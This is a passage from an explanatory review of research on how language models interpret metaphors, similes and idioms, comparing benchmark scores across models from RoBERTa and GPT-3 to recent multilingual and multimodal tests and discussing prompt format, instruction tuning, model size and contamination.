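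The smaller RoBERTa had been trained on BoolQ, a general collection of yes-or-no questions with 9,427 training examples. On the figurative passages, it correctly answered 83.4% of the questions about products and 66.8% of those about restaurants. After the literal rewriting, these scores rose to 93.5% and 90%. Because the questions and answers stayed the same, the figurative wording must have caused most of the difference. The rewriting may have made some questions too easy, as when "slays" became "is really good", but RoBERTa scored almost the same on passages that were literal to begin with.

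The larger drop on restaurant reviews is probably due to the kinds of figurative language in them. In samples of 100 passages from each source, the restaurant reviews had fewer similes but more exaggeration (44 against 18) and more sarcasm (20 against 2). Training on general questions worked reasonably well for the product reviews, where most passages contain a simile.

Rakshit and Flanigan (2023), in *Does the “most sinfully decadent cake ever” taste good?*, enlarged the benchmark to 1,000 questions and tried more kinds of training. These are the accuracies on figurative passages, in per cent:

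| Model | Products | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 71.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 85.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on BoolQ | 86.3 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on BoolQ | 83.2 | 66.8 |
| RoBERTa, also fine-tuned on review questions | 95.3 | 92.3 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 91.0 | 87.4 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| ChatGPT, rewriting the passage first | 94.7 | 91.6 |

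For the review questions, ChatGPT generated about 7,200 new questions and answers based on other Amazon and Yelp reviews. Training on them raised RoBERTa's score on the restaurant questions by 25 points, so on this benchmark the small model needed examples of the task, but people didn't have to write them.

ChatGPT, which already had instruction tuning, came within five points of that RoBERTa without task training or examples. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered its score on restaurants by almost seven points. When the examples also showed it how to restate the passage literally before answering, it scored within a point of RoBERTa. Rakshit and Flanigan do not report a human score, but when a second annotator answered 50 of the figurative questions, agreement with the first was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. People would therefore probably score in the high nineties, a few points above both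 models.

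## Could the largest models of 2022 do without fine-tuning?

The largest models of 2022 could handle conventional metaphors almost as well as people without fine-tuning on the task. On the MiQA test by Comșa and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 scored within a point of people when given five worked examples in the prompt, and the largest PaLM scored within about four. The smaller GPT-3 models did no better than guessing. There was less evidence on less familiar metaphors.

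### Rejecting the literal reading

Comșa and colleagues wrote 150 sets of four sentences by hand, starting from 100 basic metaphors that the linguist Joseph Grady compiled in 1997. These metaphors, such as speaking of understanding as seeing, are conventional and learned early in childhood. Each set contains a metaphorical statement, a literal one, and an implication of each. In one set, "A plan is not solid" implies "We should not follow it", while "A table is not solid" implies "A hammer could break it".

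Every set produces two questions. The "implies" question gives the model the statement about the plan and asks which it could imply, that a hammer could break the plan or that we should not follow it. The hammer answer is wrong because it would follow only if the plan were a physical object. The "implied-by" question gives the model "A hammer could break it" and asks whether the statement about the table or the one about the plan implies this. The correct answer is the literal statement about the table. A model that always chose sentences about physical things would get every "implies" question wrong and every "implied-by" question right, so it would score 50%.

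The table shows accuracy in per cent with zero, one and five worked examples in the prompt. The human scores come from 15 adult volunteers, who saw no examples. DeBERTaV3 is a masked model that other researchers had trained on general natural language inference.

| Model | "Implies", 0 | 1 | 5 | "Implied by", 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 52.3 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 46.3 |
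| GPT-3 Babbage | 50.7 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 50.7 | 57.3 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 89.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 77.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 54.0 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 53.7 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 65.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 89.7 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 71.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| DeBERTaV3, 44 million | 78.0 | – | – | 74.0 | – | – |
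| DeBERTaV3, 86 million | 82.7 | – | – | 70.7 | – | – |
| DeBERTaV3, 304 million | 80.0 | – | – | 76.7 | – | – |
| People | 99.6 | – | – | 96.4 | – | – |

With 150 questions of each kind, guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%, and the three smaller GPT-3 models always scored within that range. Davinci and the largest PaLM scored far above it even without examples, but were still about 10 points below people on the "implies" questions and 19 to 25 points below on the "implied-by" ones. With five examples, Davinci got only one or two fewer questions right than people did on each half of the test.

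Most of the improvement on the "implies" questions came from the first example, which raised Davinci's score by more than eight points. The next four together added one point. A model can't learn what a solid plan is from an example about a different metaphor, so the first example probably helped by showing what sort of answer to give.

The examples could also have taught a shortcut, because the right answer to an "implies" question is never the physical one. To check for this, Comșa and colleagues ran the largest PaLM with control prompts that left out the statement linking the two answers. One was empty and the other asked the model to pick a statement. With five examples, the control scores ranged from 47.0% to 58.7%, so PaLM must have been using the statement in the real test. Comșa and colleagues did not report the same check for Davinci.

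PaLM needed more examples to do well on the open questions, which asked whether a metaphor could imply its literal misreading. It scored 71.7% with no examples, 73.1% with one and 88.9% with five. The correct answer to all 150 questions was no, so a model with a general tendency to say no would have scored well. But the researchers drew the examples from a pool that also contained valid inferences, so the improvement is unlikely to come from that tendency alone. They gave no human score for these questions and assumed that people would be nearly perfect.

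### Why did Davinci score 89% here and 68% on Fig-QA?

Corrected for guessing, Davinci's zero-shot scores are about 79% on the "implies" questions and 37% on Fig-QA, a very large difference for two metaphor tests published in the same year.

Much of the difference between Fig-QA and MiQA scores seems to come from the questions themselves, since masked models show a similar difference. RoBERTa scored 66.32% on Fig-QA after general inference training, while the three DeBERTaV3 models scored 78% to 83% on MiQA's "implies" questions after similar training. These models read one answer at a time without a prompt, so neither the choice of prompt nor the version of GPT-3 can explain the difference between their scores. DeBERTaV3 is a newer design, but even its 44-million-parameter version, about an eighth of RoBERTa's size, did much better on MiQA than RoBERTa did on Fig-QA.

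The MiQA questions are easier than Fig-QA's in at least two ways. Their metaphors are in common use, whereas the Fig-QA workers were instructed to invent theirs. Their wrong answers are also easier to rule out. People follow plans but don't hit them with hammers, so a model could choose correctly from the word "plan" without working out what "solid" means. In Fig-QA, both answers concern the topic, as with "committed" and "uncommitted", and only the vehicle determines which is correct.

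Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, found some support for this second point. In one of their questions, a man calls investors squirrels collecting nuts, and the task is to choose what he means. Across the metaphor questions, two of the best models preferred wrong answers like "The investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do" to fully literal ones, such as one in which the company hires squirrels. If strong models seldom choose completely literal readings, a test whose wrong answers are all completely literal will overstate their ability.

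Scores also depend on how the question is asked. Comșa and colleagues listed both answers in the prompt, while Liu and colleagues used the forward score, which is biased towards likely answers. Prystawski, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) also listed the options in *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models*, but used much stranger metaphors. They wrote four paraphrases for each of 280 metaphors from a 1988 psychology collection and graded them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). For "A bagpipe is a newborn baby", the best paraphrase describes the bagpipe as loud, the next as delicate, the third as a musical instrument, and the worst as quiet.

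Given ten solved examples, Davinci averaged 3.71 on 150 test metaphors, where random choice would average 2.5. The average loss was 0.29 points, and each choice other than the best loses between one and three points. If *w* is the share of such choices, then

*w* ≤ 0.29 ≤ 3*w*

so Davinci picked the best paraphrase for between 71% and 90% of the metaphors. It averaged only 2.73 when the researchers removed the metaphor and left the options, which means that the options alone gave little away. Familiarity made a small difference: its average was 0.13 points lower on the 30 least familiar metaphors than on the 30 most familiar. Unfamiliarity by itself therefore can't explain Davinci's low score on Fig-QA. There is no human score for comparison, however, and the researchers graded the paraphrases by their own judgement.

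Listing the answer options in the prompt seems to help only large models. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind researchers reported that it raised the accuracy of their largest model, Gopher, on a reading comprehension test but lowered the accuracy of smaller models. GPT-3 Curie fits this pattern. It scored 65.35% on Fig-QA, where it saw one answer at a time, but 50.7% on the easier "implies" questions, where it saw both. On the paraphrase test, it averaged 2.49 with the metaphor and 2.52 without it. When Prystawski and colleagues prompted Curie to reason first, it wrote that a flower is beautiful but then chose "Love is an emotion" as the meaning of "Love is a flower", although another option contained the word "beautiful". Curie's failure on MiQA is therefore partly a failure to handle multiple-choice prompts, so the gap between small and large models on that test exaggerates the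 difference in how well they interpret metaphors.

The same explanation may account for the different effects of worked examples. The MiQA examples showed a choice between two answers, but the examples that failed to help on Fig-QA did not.

Comșa and colleagues also used the test questions to pick the best of four prompt wordings for each model. Even if the four wordings were equally good, picking the highest score would add two or three points to an 89% result by chance. Real differences between wordings could be larger, but they did not publish the scores for the other three. Their prompt for Davinci ended with "It could imply", which leads naturally into one of the two options. Prystawski and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their prompts on a separate set of 100 metaphors.

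The remaining possible explanation for the difference is the version of GPT-3. Comșa and colleagues call their model only "DaVinci", even in the appendix that lists the prompts, so it could have been the original model or the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Prystawski and colleagues used text-davinci-002, and a later paper attributes the Fig-QA score to it as well. If Comșa and colleagues also used it, the version explains none of the difference. In any case, PaLM scored 89.7% without instruction tuning, so an ordinary pretrained model could do as well.

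### Is it size that matters?

BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers contributed by 2022. Several concern figurative language. In one, the model judges whether a sentence correctly paraphrases a metaphor. In another, it picks the odd metaphor out of a group, and in a third, it identifies which figure of speech a sentence contains, with simile among the choices.

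The DeepMind researchers tested six models of different sizes on these tasks, with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the company then compared Gopher, the largest of the six, with a newer model called Chinchilla. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Metaphor paraphrase | Odd metaphor | Figure of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
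| Gopher family | 44 million | 61.3 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| Gopher family | 117 million | 56.5 | 15.9 | 3.6 |
| Gopher family | 417 million | 51.9 | 25.0 | 1.8 |
| Gopher family | 1.4 billion | 61.0 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Gopher family | 7.1 billion | 47.1 | 15.9 | 12.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 59.3 | 38.6 | 52.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 93.1 | 68.8 | 63.3 |

Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, did no better on the paraphrase task than a model with 44 million. Chinchilla scored 93.1% with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so the Gopher results did not show that larger models could never learn the task.

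The main difference between the two is how much text they learned from. Gopher's training covered about 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla's about 1.4 trillion, drawn from the same dataset. A common estimate of the computation needed for training, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. This gives about 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The two models therefore cost about the same to train, but Chinchilla saw 20 tokens for every parameter and Gopher only about one. Most large models of the time had the same shortage of training text as Gopher, so their weak results on metaphor are poor evidence of what a model of that size could learn.

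Scores on the other two tasks are much less precise. Gopher's percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 44 and 55 questions, which implies margins of error of 13 or 14 points. Chinchilla's 30-point lead on the odd-metaphor task is too large to be luck, but its lead of about 11 points on figures of speech could be.

Neither set of results includes human scores for these tasks. Synced (2022) reported that the largest PaLM beat the average human rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks. However, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models in the original 2022 BIG-bench results averaged below 20 on a scale where human experts would score close to 100. These overall figures don't show how people would do on the metaphor tasks, so it is unclear whether Chinchilla's 93.1% is near the human level.

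Some researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the metaphor paraphrase task among those that emerge in PaLM at 64 billion parameters, and The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models* lists figure-of-speech detection among those that emerge in GPT-3 at 175 billion. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), an ability can appear in a smaller model if the training data are better, so these sizes are not fixed thresholds. The Chinchilla result is consistent with this.

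The suddenness may also be partly an effect of measurement, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argues for emergent abilities in general. Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first. If the probability of the right answer rose steadily from 30% to 49% as models grew, accuracy on that question would stay at zero, then jump to one once the probability passed 50%. On the "implies" questions, PaLM's apparent jump also depends on whether the prompt includes examples. The three sizes scored 54.0%, 53.7% and 89.7% without examples, and 51.0%, 66.3% and 96.3% with five, which looks more gradual. Comșa and colleagues also had no PaLM model between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so they could not see how scores changed between those sizes.

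Instruction tuning can apparently reduce the size a model needs. Hu and colleagues tested seven models and 374 people on what speakers in short stories meant by metaphors, irony and other indirect language. The models chose from numbered options without seeing any examples. Three models with fewer than a billion parameters did no better than chance. The best included text-davinci-002 and Flan-T5 XL, which has only three billion parameters but was instruction-tuned on about 1,800 tasks. Both were above chance on metaphors, and the best models came close to people on some types of question. Another three-billion-parameter model, with different instruction tuning, did worse than Flan-T5 XL, so size wasn't the only factor. The test had only 20 to 40 questions of each type, and its one model without instruction tuning was the small GPT-2, so we can't tell how much the tuning contributed. Still,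 PaLM with 62 billion parameters and no instruction tuning was at chance on MiQA without examples, which suggests that the tuning helped considerably.

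## Do later models still need task fine-tuning?

Large models released since 2023 have mostly not needed task fine-tuning for English metaphors. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 91.27% on Fig-QA with no training on the task, about the same as the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Newer models also interpret most idioms correctly in many other languages. They still score below native speakers on some tests, and researchers have rarely checked whether fine-tuning would close those gaps.

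### GPT-4 on Fig-QA

Ichien and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with all 1,146 test questions, and it answered about 1,046 correctly (91.27%). RoBERTa had scored 90.32% after training on thousands of similar metaphors. GPT-4's lead of 0.95 points, or about 11 questions, is within the margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the two models could easily be equally good. But GPT-4 had no task fine-tuning, and the best earlier score without it was GPT-3's 68.41%.

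About 38 of GPT-4's 100 mistakes were the replies that rejected both answers. If we leave those questions out, its score is

91.27 / (100 − 3.35) ≈ 94.4%

which is the same as the human score of 94.42%. This is slightly generous to GPT-4, because the questions it rejected were probably harder than average. If GPT-4 had instead guessed on the questions it rejected, it would have scored about 92.9%. By any of these counts it was within about three points of people, and the human score is itself uncertain by about two points.

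### Metaphors from Serbian poetry

Ichien and colleagues set a harder test than Fig-QA's simple sentences, using 55 metaphors that a literary expert had collected from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems. They put each into the form "X is Y" and used English translations, such as "A waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse". GPT-4 and 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote interpretations. The instructions called each sentence an "expression" and did not mention metaphor.

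Three other students scored the interpretations from 0 to 2, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. An interpretation earned 2 points if it gave the topic an apt property of the vehicle, and 0 if it was blank or made no comparison. GPT-4 had a higher average score than any of the 39 students.

The students took part for course credit and may not have tried very hard. The statistical evidence for GPT-4's lead is also modest (p = 0.045, against the usual threshold of 0.05), partly because the analysis counts GPT-4 as a single participant. The result is still much stronger evidence of interpretation than a multiple-choice score, because GPT-4 had to supply the meaning itself.

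Half of the interpretations were of reversed metaphors, such as "A butterfly is a man" instead of "A man is a butterfly". The students read 50% of the reversed metaphors as if they were the right way round, for example by writing about the man rather than the butterfly. GPT-4 did this for 56%, mostly for the same ones (the correlation was 0.79). Ichien and colleagues connect this with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that listeners assume a speaker is trying to communicate something sensible. GPT-4 could also have followed the more familiar word order in its training text.

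The metaphors might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers checked for this. They asked GPT-4 about two publications that discussed some of the metaphors, and it could summarise one but could not quote any metaphor from it. They then listed 65 of the original poems in Serbian, and GPT-4 replied that it could analyse 14. When they gave it those 14 poems with the metaphorical lines removed, it could not restore any of the missing lines.

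They also searched the web for the English versions and found that 19 of the 55 had appeared online before 2022. For example, "Love is radiance" appears in an unrelated poem from 2016. Both GPT-4 and the students scored higher on these 19, but GPT-4's lead was no larger on them than on the rest. Memorised text is therefore unlikely to explain its lead, although 55 metaphors are too few to rule out a small effect.

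GPT-4 interpreted eight short English poems that were not available when OpenAI collected its training data. The poet and editor Koon Woon graded the interpretations without knowing their origin, and rated seven excellent and one good. Woon had written three of the poems, and Keith Holyoak, one of the researchers, had written another three. Woon eventually suspected that a program had written the interpretations, and compared them to a meal that looks right but has no "zesty taste". The grades are one critic's opinion, and there were no human interpretations of the same poems for comparison. Woon thought much less of two poems that GPT-4 wrote.

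### Which change made the difference?

At least three things changed between the GPT-3 and GPT-4 results on Fig-QA. GPT-4 is probably much larger. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, but Ichien and colleagues put it at 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. The question format changed too, since only GPT-4 was given both answers together.

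The best evidence on instruction tuning comes from tests of a related kind of implied meaning. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on short dialogues in which the reply means yes or no without saying so. In one, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and Juan replies "I have to work". A model is right if it gives a higher probability to the text ending "which means no" than to the one ending "which means yes". The two texts differ by only one word, which avoids most of the problems with answer length and wording that affect Fig-QA.

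The test has 600 dialogues, and the researchers worded each question in six ways. The table gives average accuracy in per cent with zero, one and five examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Instruction tuning | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, larger | none | 55.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | none | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere, 52 billion | none | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
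| Flan-T5, 11 billion | one instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | one instruction per example | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | one instruction per example | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | one instruction per example | 71.2 | 74.3 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4 | one instruction per example | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| People | – | 86.2 | – | – |

The two Cohere models are the closest thing to a controlled experiment, because the company made Cohere-command by instruction-tuning the other. Tuning raised accuracy by less than two points when the prompt had no examples, but by about ten points when it had one or five. The first example probably showed the model what form the answer should take, as with Davinci on MiQA. This fits with another result from Ruis and colleagues, who gave the examples random yes and no labels and found that accuracy did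 not fall.

Instruction tuning seems to explain only part of the improvement across the GPT models. Without examples, text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, scored 14.6 points higher than the original, and GPT-4 scored another 9.5 points higher. With five examples, the gains were 5.8 and 7.5 points. Tuning therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the total improvement without examples and less than half with five. The rest must come from other changes OpenAI made, such as to the model's size or training data.

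Larger tuned models also scored higher. Without examples, the four sizes of the text-davinci-001 series, from smallest to largest, scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3%. Even after instruction tuning, the smallest model scored close to chance.

The kind of tuning seems to matter too. Annotators wrote one instruction per dataset for Flan-T5, which did little better than the untuned models. Ruis and colleagues think giving every training example its own instruction helps because it makes the training more varied, but they acknowledge they can't be certain because companies keep their training details secret. Flan-T5 did fairly well on metaphors when Hu and colleagues gave it numbered options, so its low score here may be specific to this test.

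GPT-4 reached 86.5%, level with the average person, when the five examples in the prompt showed the reasoning before each answer. In one dialogue, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station, and the reply is "You can't rely on it". GPT-4 had wrongly interpreted this as a no with all six prompt wordings. When it wrote out its reasoning, it correctly concluded with five of the six that there is a bus, but an unreliable one.

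It is unclear how much of GPT-4's improvement on Fig-QA came from the way Ichien and colleagues asked the question. GPT-3 Davinci did far better on MiQA, where the prompt listed both answers, than on Fig-QA, but MiQA's questions were also easier. Kabra and colleagues scored text-davinci-003 on Fig-QA by comparing probabilities, and it reached only 74.86% despite its instruction tuning. Giving text-davinci-003 the same prompt as GPT-4 would have shown how much the wording mattered, but neither team did.

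### The newest Fig-QA scores

The most recent Fig-QA scores come from a study that Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri published in July 2025. There appear to be none for models released in 2026. The best model was Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which scored 89.48% without fine-tuning. The study covered instruction-tuned models of different sizes and used two kinds of prompt with examples. One gave an example of each possible answer, and the other also explained the steps for solving the task. The scores are in per cent:

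| Models (parameters in billions) | Smaller, examples | Smaller, examples and steps | Larger, examples | Larger, examples and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8) and Llama 3.3 (70) | 58.04 | 76.17 | 89.08 | 89.48 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 72) | 72.21 | 74.91 | 85.05 | 85.24 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27) | 68.46 | 70.93 | 81.99 | 81.58 |

The larger model in each family scored at least ten points higher than the smaller one with either prompt, and the wording of the prompt mattered mostly for the small models. With no examples or explanation of the task, the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 50.18% on Fig-QA, which is what guessing would give, while the larger Llama scored 89.21%. Instruction tuning alone therefore did not make the smaller model good at Fig-QA.

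A small model can still do very well after task fine-tuning. RoBERTa scored 90.32%, slightly above a Llama model 200 times its size. Anyone who needs a cheap model for one narrow task might therefore prefer to fine-tune.

The comparison between Llama and RoBERTa is only approximate, and not just because it mixes the development and test sets. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri asked for a separate yes or no on whether each answer followed from the metaphor, so the models never chose between two answers. We can estimate what the same judgements would give as a choice. If a model judges both answers to a metaphor correctly, it would choose the right one. If it judges only one correctly, it has said yes to both or no to both, and would have to guess. So

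score as a choice = P(both right) + ½ × P(one right)

which equals the share of single judgements that are right, or 89.48%. A model that slightly preferred the right answer in the tied cases would do better than guess, so asking Llama to choose would probably have raised its score a little. The models could also produce only about five tokens per answer, which left no room to write out any reasoning.

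On four other benchmarks of figurative inference, the best prompted model beat the older comparison score by 6 to 14 points. But three of those older scores came from models trained only on general inference, so those comparisons don't show that prompting beats task fine-tuning. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute much of the models' success to surface features of the sentences.

### Could the models have seen the questions?

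A model could answer a benchmark's questions from memory if it read them and their answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Contamination is unlikely to explain GPT-4's score, because its training data ends in September 2021 and Liu and colleagues released Fig-QA in June 2022. Some of the metaphors were not original, so GPT-4 had probably seen some of the comparisons elsewhere, but not the questions themselves.

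Later models don't have this protection. Llama 3.3 came out more than two years after Fig-QA, and its score of 89.48% is on the development set, whose answers are public, unlike the test set's.

There are some signs that contamination did not have a large effect. The smaller Llama model also came out after Fig-QA, yet it scored at chance without examples. No model scored near 100%, as one that had memorised the answers might. But larger models memorise more of their training data, so this does not rule out a large effect on Llama 3.3. New metaphors written to the same instructions would be a better test.

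Contamination is harder to define for idioms. People learn what "kick the bucket" means by hearing it, and a model that learned the meaning from its training text has done much the same. It is more useful to ask whether the model can use that knowledge in a sentence it has not seen.

### Fig-QA in seven other languages

All the models discussed so far did best in English, which dominates their training text. In 2023, Kabra and colleagues created MABL, a set of 6,366 figurative sentences in the same format as Fig-QA. At least two native speakers of each of seven languages wrote the sentences, so that the comparisons would come from their own cultures. One Kannada sentence describes food as being as sweet as neem, a bitter herb, to mean that it is not sweet. When the researchers translated the sentences into English and listed the objects in them, only six appeared in every language: sky, ant,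 ocean, fire, sun and day.

MABL has no training set. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R, the multilingual version of RoBERTa, on English Fig-QA questions and tested it on the other languages. They also tested text-davinci-003 without fine-tuning. Both models answered the questions once in the original language and once after machine translation into English. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Language | XLM-R, original | XLM-R, translated | text-davinci-003, original | text-davinci-003, translated |
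|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.50 | – | 74.86 | – |
| Indonesian | 78.09 | 77.51 | 64.21 | 66.93 |
| Hindi | 67.58 | 67.82 | 50.60 | 59.62 |
| Javanese | 60.93 | 68.13 | 51.00 | 62.17 |
| Sundanese | 60.40 | 70.07 | 49.67 | 58.33 |
| Swahili | 58.16 | 75.29 | 54.83 | 65.33 |
| Kannada | 58.08 | 63.67 | 50.08 | 57.85 |
| Yoruba | – | – | 50.27 | 48.77 |

Task fine-tuning in English carried over well to Indonesian, which made up a large part of XLM-R's pretraining text, but poorly to Kannada and Swahili, which made up very little of it. Fine-tuning on a task evidently can't compensate for poor knowledge of the language.

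Kabra and colleagues use translation to separate two causes of the losses. They attribute the points it recovers to language and the remaining gap from the English score to different concepts. For Swahili, translation recovered 17 of the 23 points that XLM-R had lost, which suggests that language was the main problem. For Kannada, it recovered fewer than 6 of 23, so most of the loss seems to come from unfamiliar comparisons. This method probably overstates the role of culture, because machine translation makes mistakes. XLM-R answered about 16% of all the questions correctly in the original language but wrongly in translation.

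Training examples in the target language added little. The main exception was Kannada, where 50 pairs raised XLM-R's score by 3.8 points.

XLM-R did only slightly worse on the questions that annotators had labelled as cultural (61.68%, against 63.99% overall). But annotators may not notice which parts of their own knowledge are cultural, such as the fact that neem is bitter, which is common sense to someone who grew up with it.

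### Idioms in their figurative and literal senses

Models from 2025 do much better than text-davinci-003 on figurative meanings in other languages. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,278 idioms from 18 non-English languages and dialects. Native speakers wrote sentences for each idiom. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues and the answer options, which native speakers then revised.

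Most of the idioms also appear in a literal sense, as when someone really does kick a bucket. The question is always what the phrase means. The four options include the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers, so guessing would score 25%. These are the scores of the two best models, in per cent, without examples or fine-tuning:

| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
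|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian | 97.0 | 35.2 | 98.6 | 40.2 |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic | 97.2 | 76.8 | 99.2 | 72.1 |
| 12 languages and dialects with less digital text | 86.7 | 58.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 |

These two models often read an idiom figuratively when the sentence calls for its literal meaning. This is the opposite of the worry in 2022, which was that models would take figurative language literally. When the researchers asked about idioms without a sentence, most of the strong models also preferred the figurative meaning, Gemini most strongly.

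Native speakers scored 94% on a sample from nine of the languages. The best commercial model for each language averaged 81%, and the best open model 72%. Literal uses probably account for most of the gap between native speakers and the commercial models. The Vietnamese idioms had no literal versions, and both people and models scored 100% on them. In Russian, where nearly every idiom had a literal version, people scored 99% and the best commercial model 65%. The open models sometimes had trouble with the language itself. In Yoruba, the best open model scored 23%, compared with 89% for the best commercial model.

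The models may also have made errors because the question was ambiguous. "To die" is a reasonable answer when asked what "kick the bucket" means, even if the sentence is about a real bucket. People understood which meaning the researchers wanted, but a few examples might have been enough for the models to answer as intended too.

### Examples in place of fine-tuning

A few examples can have a large effect, as a test of Moroccan Arabic shows. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) gave models an idiom, metaphor or proverb with two English translations, one literal and one giving the intended meaning. One expression translates literally as "There is dough in his belly" and means that a man is evasive. The models saw each expression both alone and in a sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score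 50%.

| Model | Alone, no examples | Alone, six examples | In a sentence, no examples | In a sentence, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.76 | 95.92 | 62.13 | 97.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.48 | 97.12 | 57.85 | 98.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.68 | 50.36 | 66.51 | 50.84 |
| Atlas-Chat, 27 billion parameters | 37.59 | 83.93 | 51.36 | 73.99 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet must have already had most of the necessary knowledge, and the six examples showed them which kind of translation to choose. The examples may also have revealed a shortcut: choosing the more natural English sentence, which is usually the intended translation. There is no human score for comparison.

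Claude Opus stayed near 50%, but this looks like a problem with the answer format. On the expressions alone, its score corresponds to 210 correct answers out of 417, and seven weaker models got either 209 or 210. Such similar scores suggest that all eight gave the same letter almost every time. When the task was to write a translation, Claude Opus with six examples did best of all the models on the same expressions, averaging 3.84 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. (Gemini did the marking, and its marks agreed well with those of native speakers on a sample.)

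Similarly, GPT-3's low scores in 2022 were partly due to how researchers obtained the answers. The size of the effect is a reason to be careful with other recent zero-shot results, such as those in *BengaliFig* (2025), where GPT-5 scored 82.3% and GPT-4.1 69.0% on 435 questions about figurative language and culture in Bengali.

### Where current models still fall short

Some weaknesses are harder to attribute to the question. *Beyond Understanding* (2025) tested whether models could identify the connotation of Arabic proverbs (the attitude they convey). Claude Sonnet 4 was correct for 71% of the proverbs, and for 87% when it was given an explanation in place of the proverb. It could therefore do the task, but did not always work out what the proverb conveyed. The sample was small, so each score has a margin of error of several percentage points.

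Models also have trouble telling real idioms from invented ones. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on supplying a Persian idiom or proverb with a given meaning, judging whether made-up expressions were real, and finding Persian equivalents for English idioms. GPT-4.1 did relatively well, but most models often accepted the fakes or invented expressions of their own. One model, asked for an idiom about a person who feels superior to others, produced "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. People can usually guess what an unfamiliar idiom means from its context, but they have to have heard it to know that it exists. These failures therefore reflect the models' knowledge of Persian more than their ability to interpret figurative language.

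Few of these studies show whether fine-tuning would help, because most only prompted the models. Almheiri and colleagues tried a lighter method than fine-tuning on two small open models. They added a fixed vector to each model's activations as it ran, to push it towards either recall or reasoning. Accuracy rose by less than one point on average, even though they picked the best place to intervene for each language and task after seeing the results.

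Researchers still fine-tune small models to detect idioms. In *IdiomX*, Sharara and Abi Akl (2026) trained RoBERTa to tell whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was figurative or literal in a sentence, and it scored 92.6%. A much simpler program that only weighed which words appeared in the sentence scored 86.5%, so the words alone must often have been enough to identify the answer in these sentences, many of which GPT-4-class models had written.

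The largest remaining gaps are in metaphors that involve images or video. On *MetaphorVU* (2026), a test of metaphors in videos, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 63.8 and people averaged 83.4. *M3R-Bench* (2026) combines images and text, and requires a model to give four pieces of information about each example, including what is being compared to what. GPT-5.5 got all four right 18.4% of the time. The most common mistake was to rely on the words, such as an advertising slogan, and ignore the picture.

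## What do the models rely on when they answer correctly?

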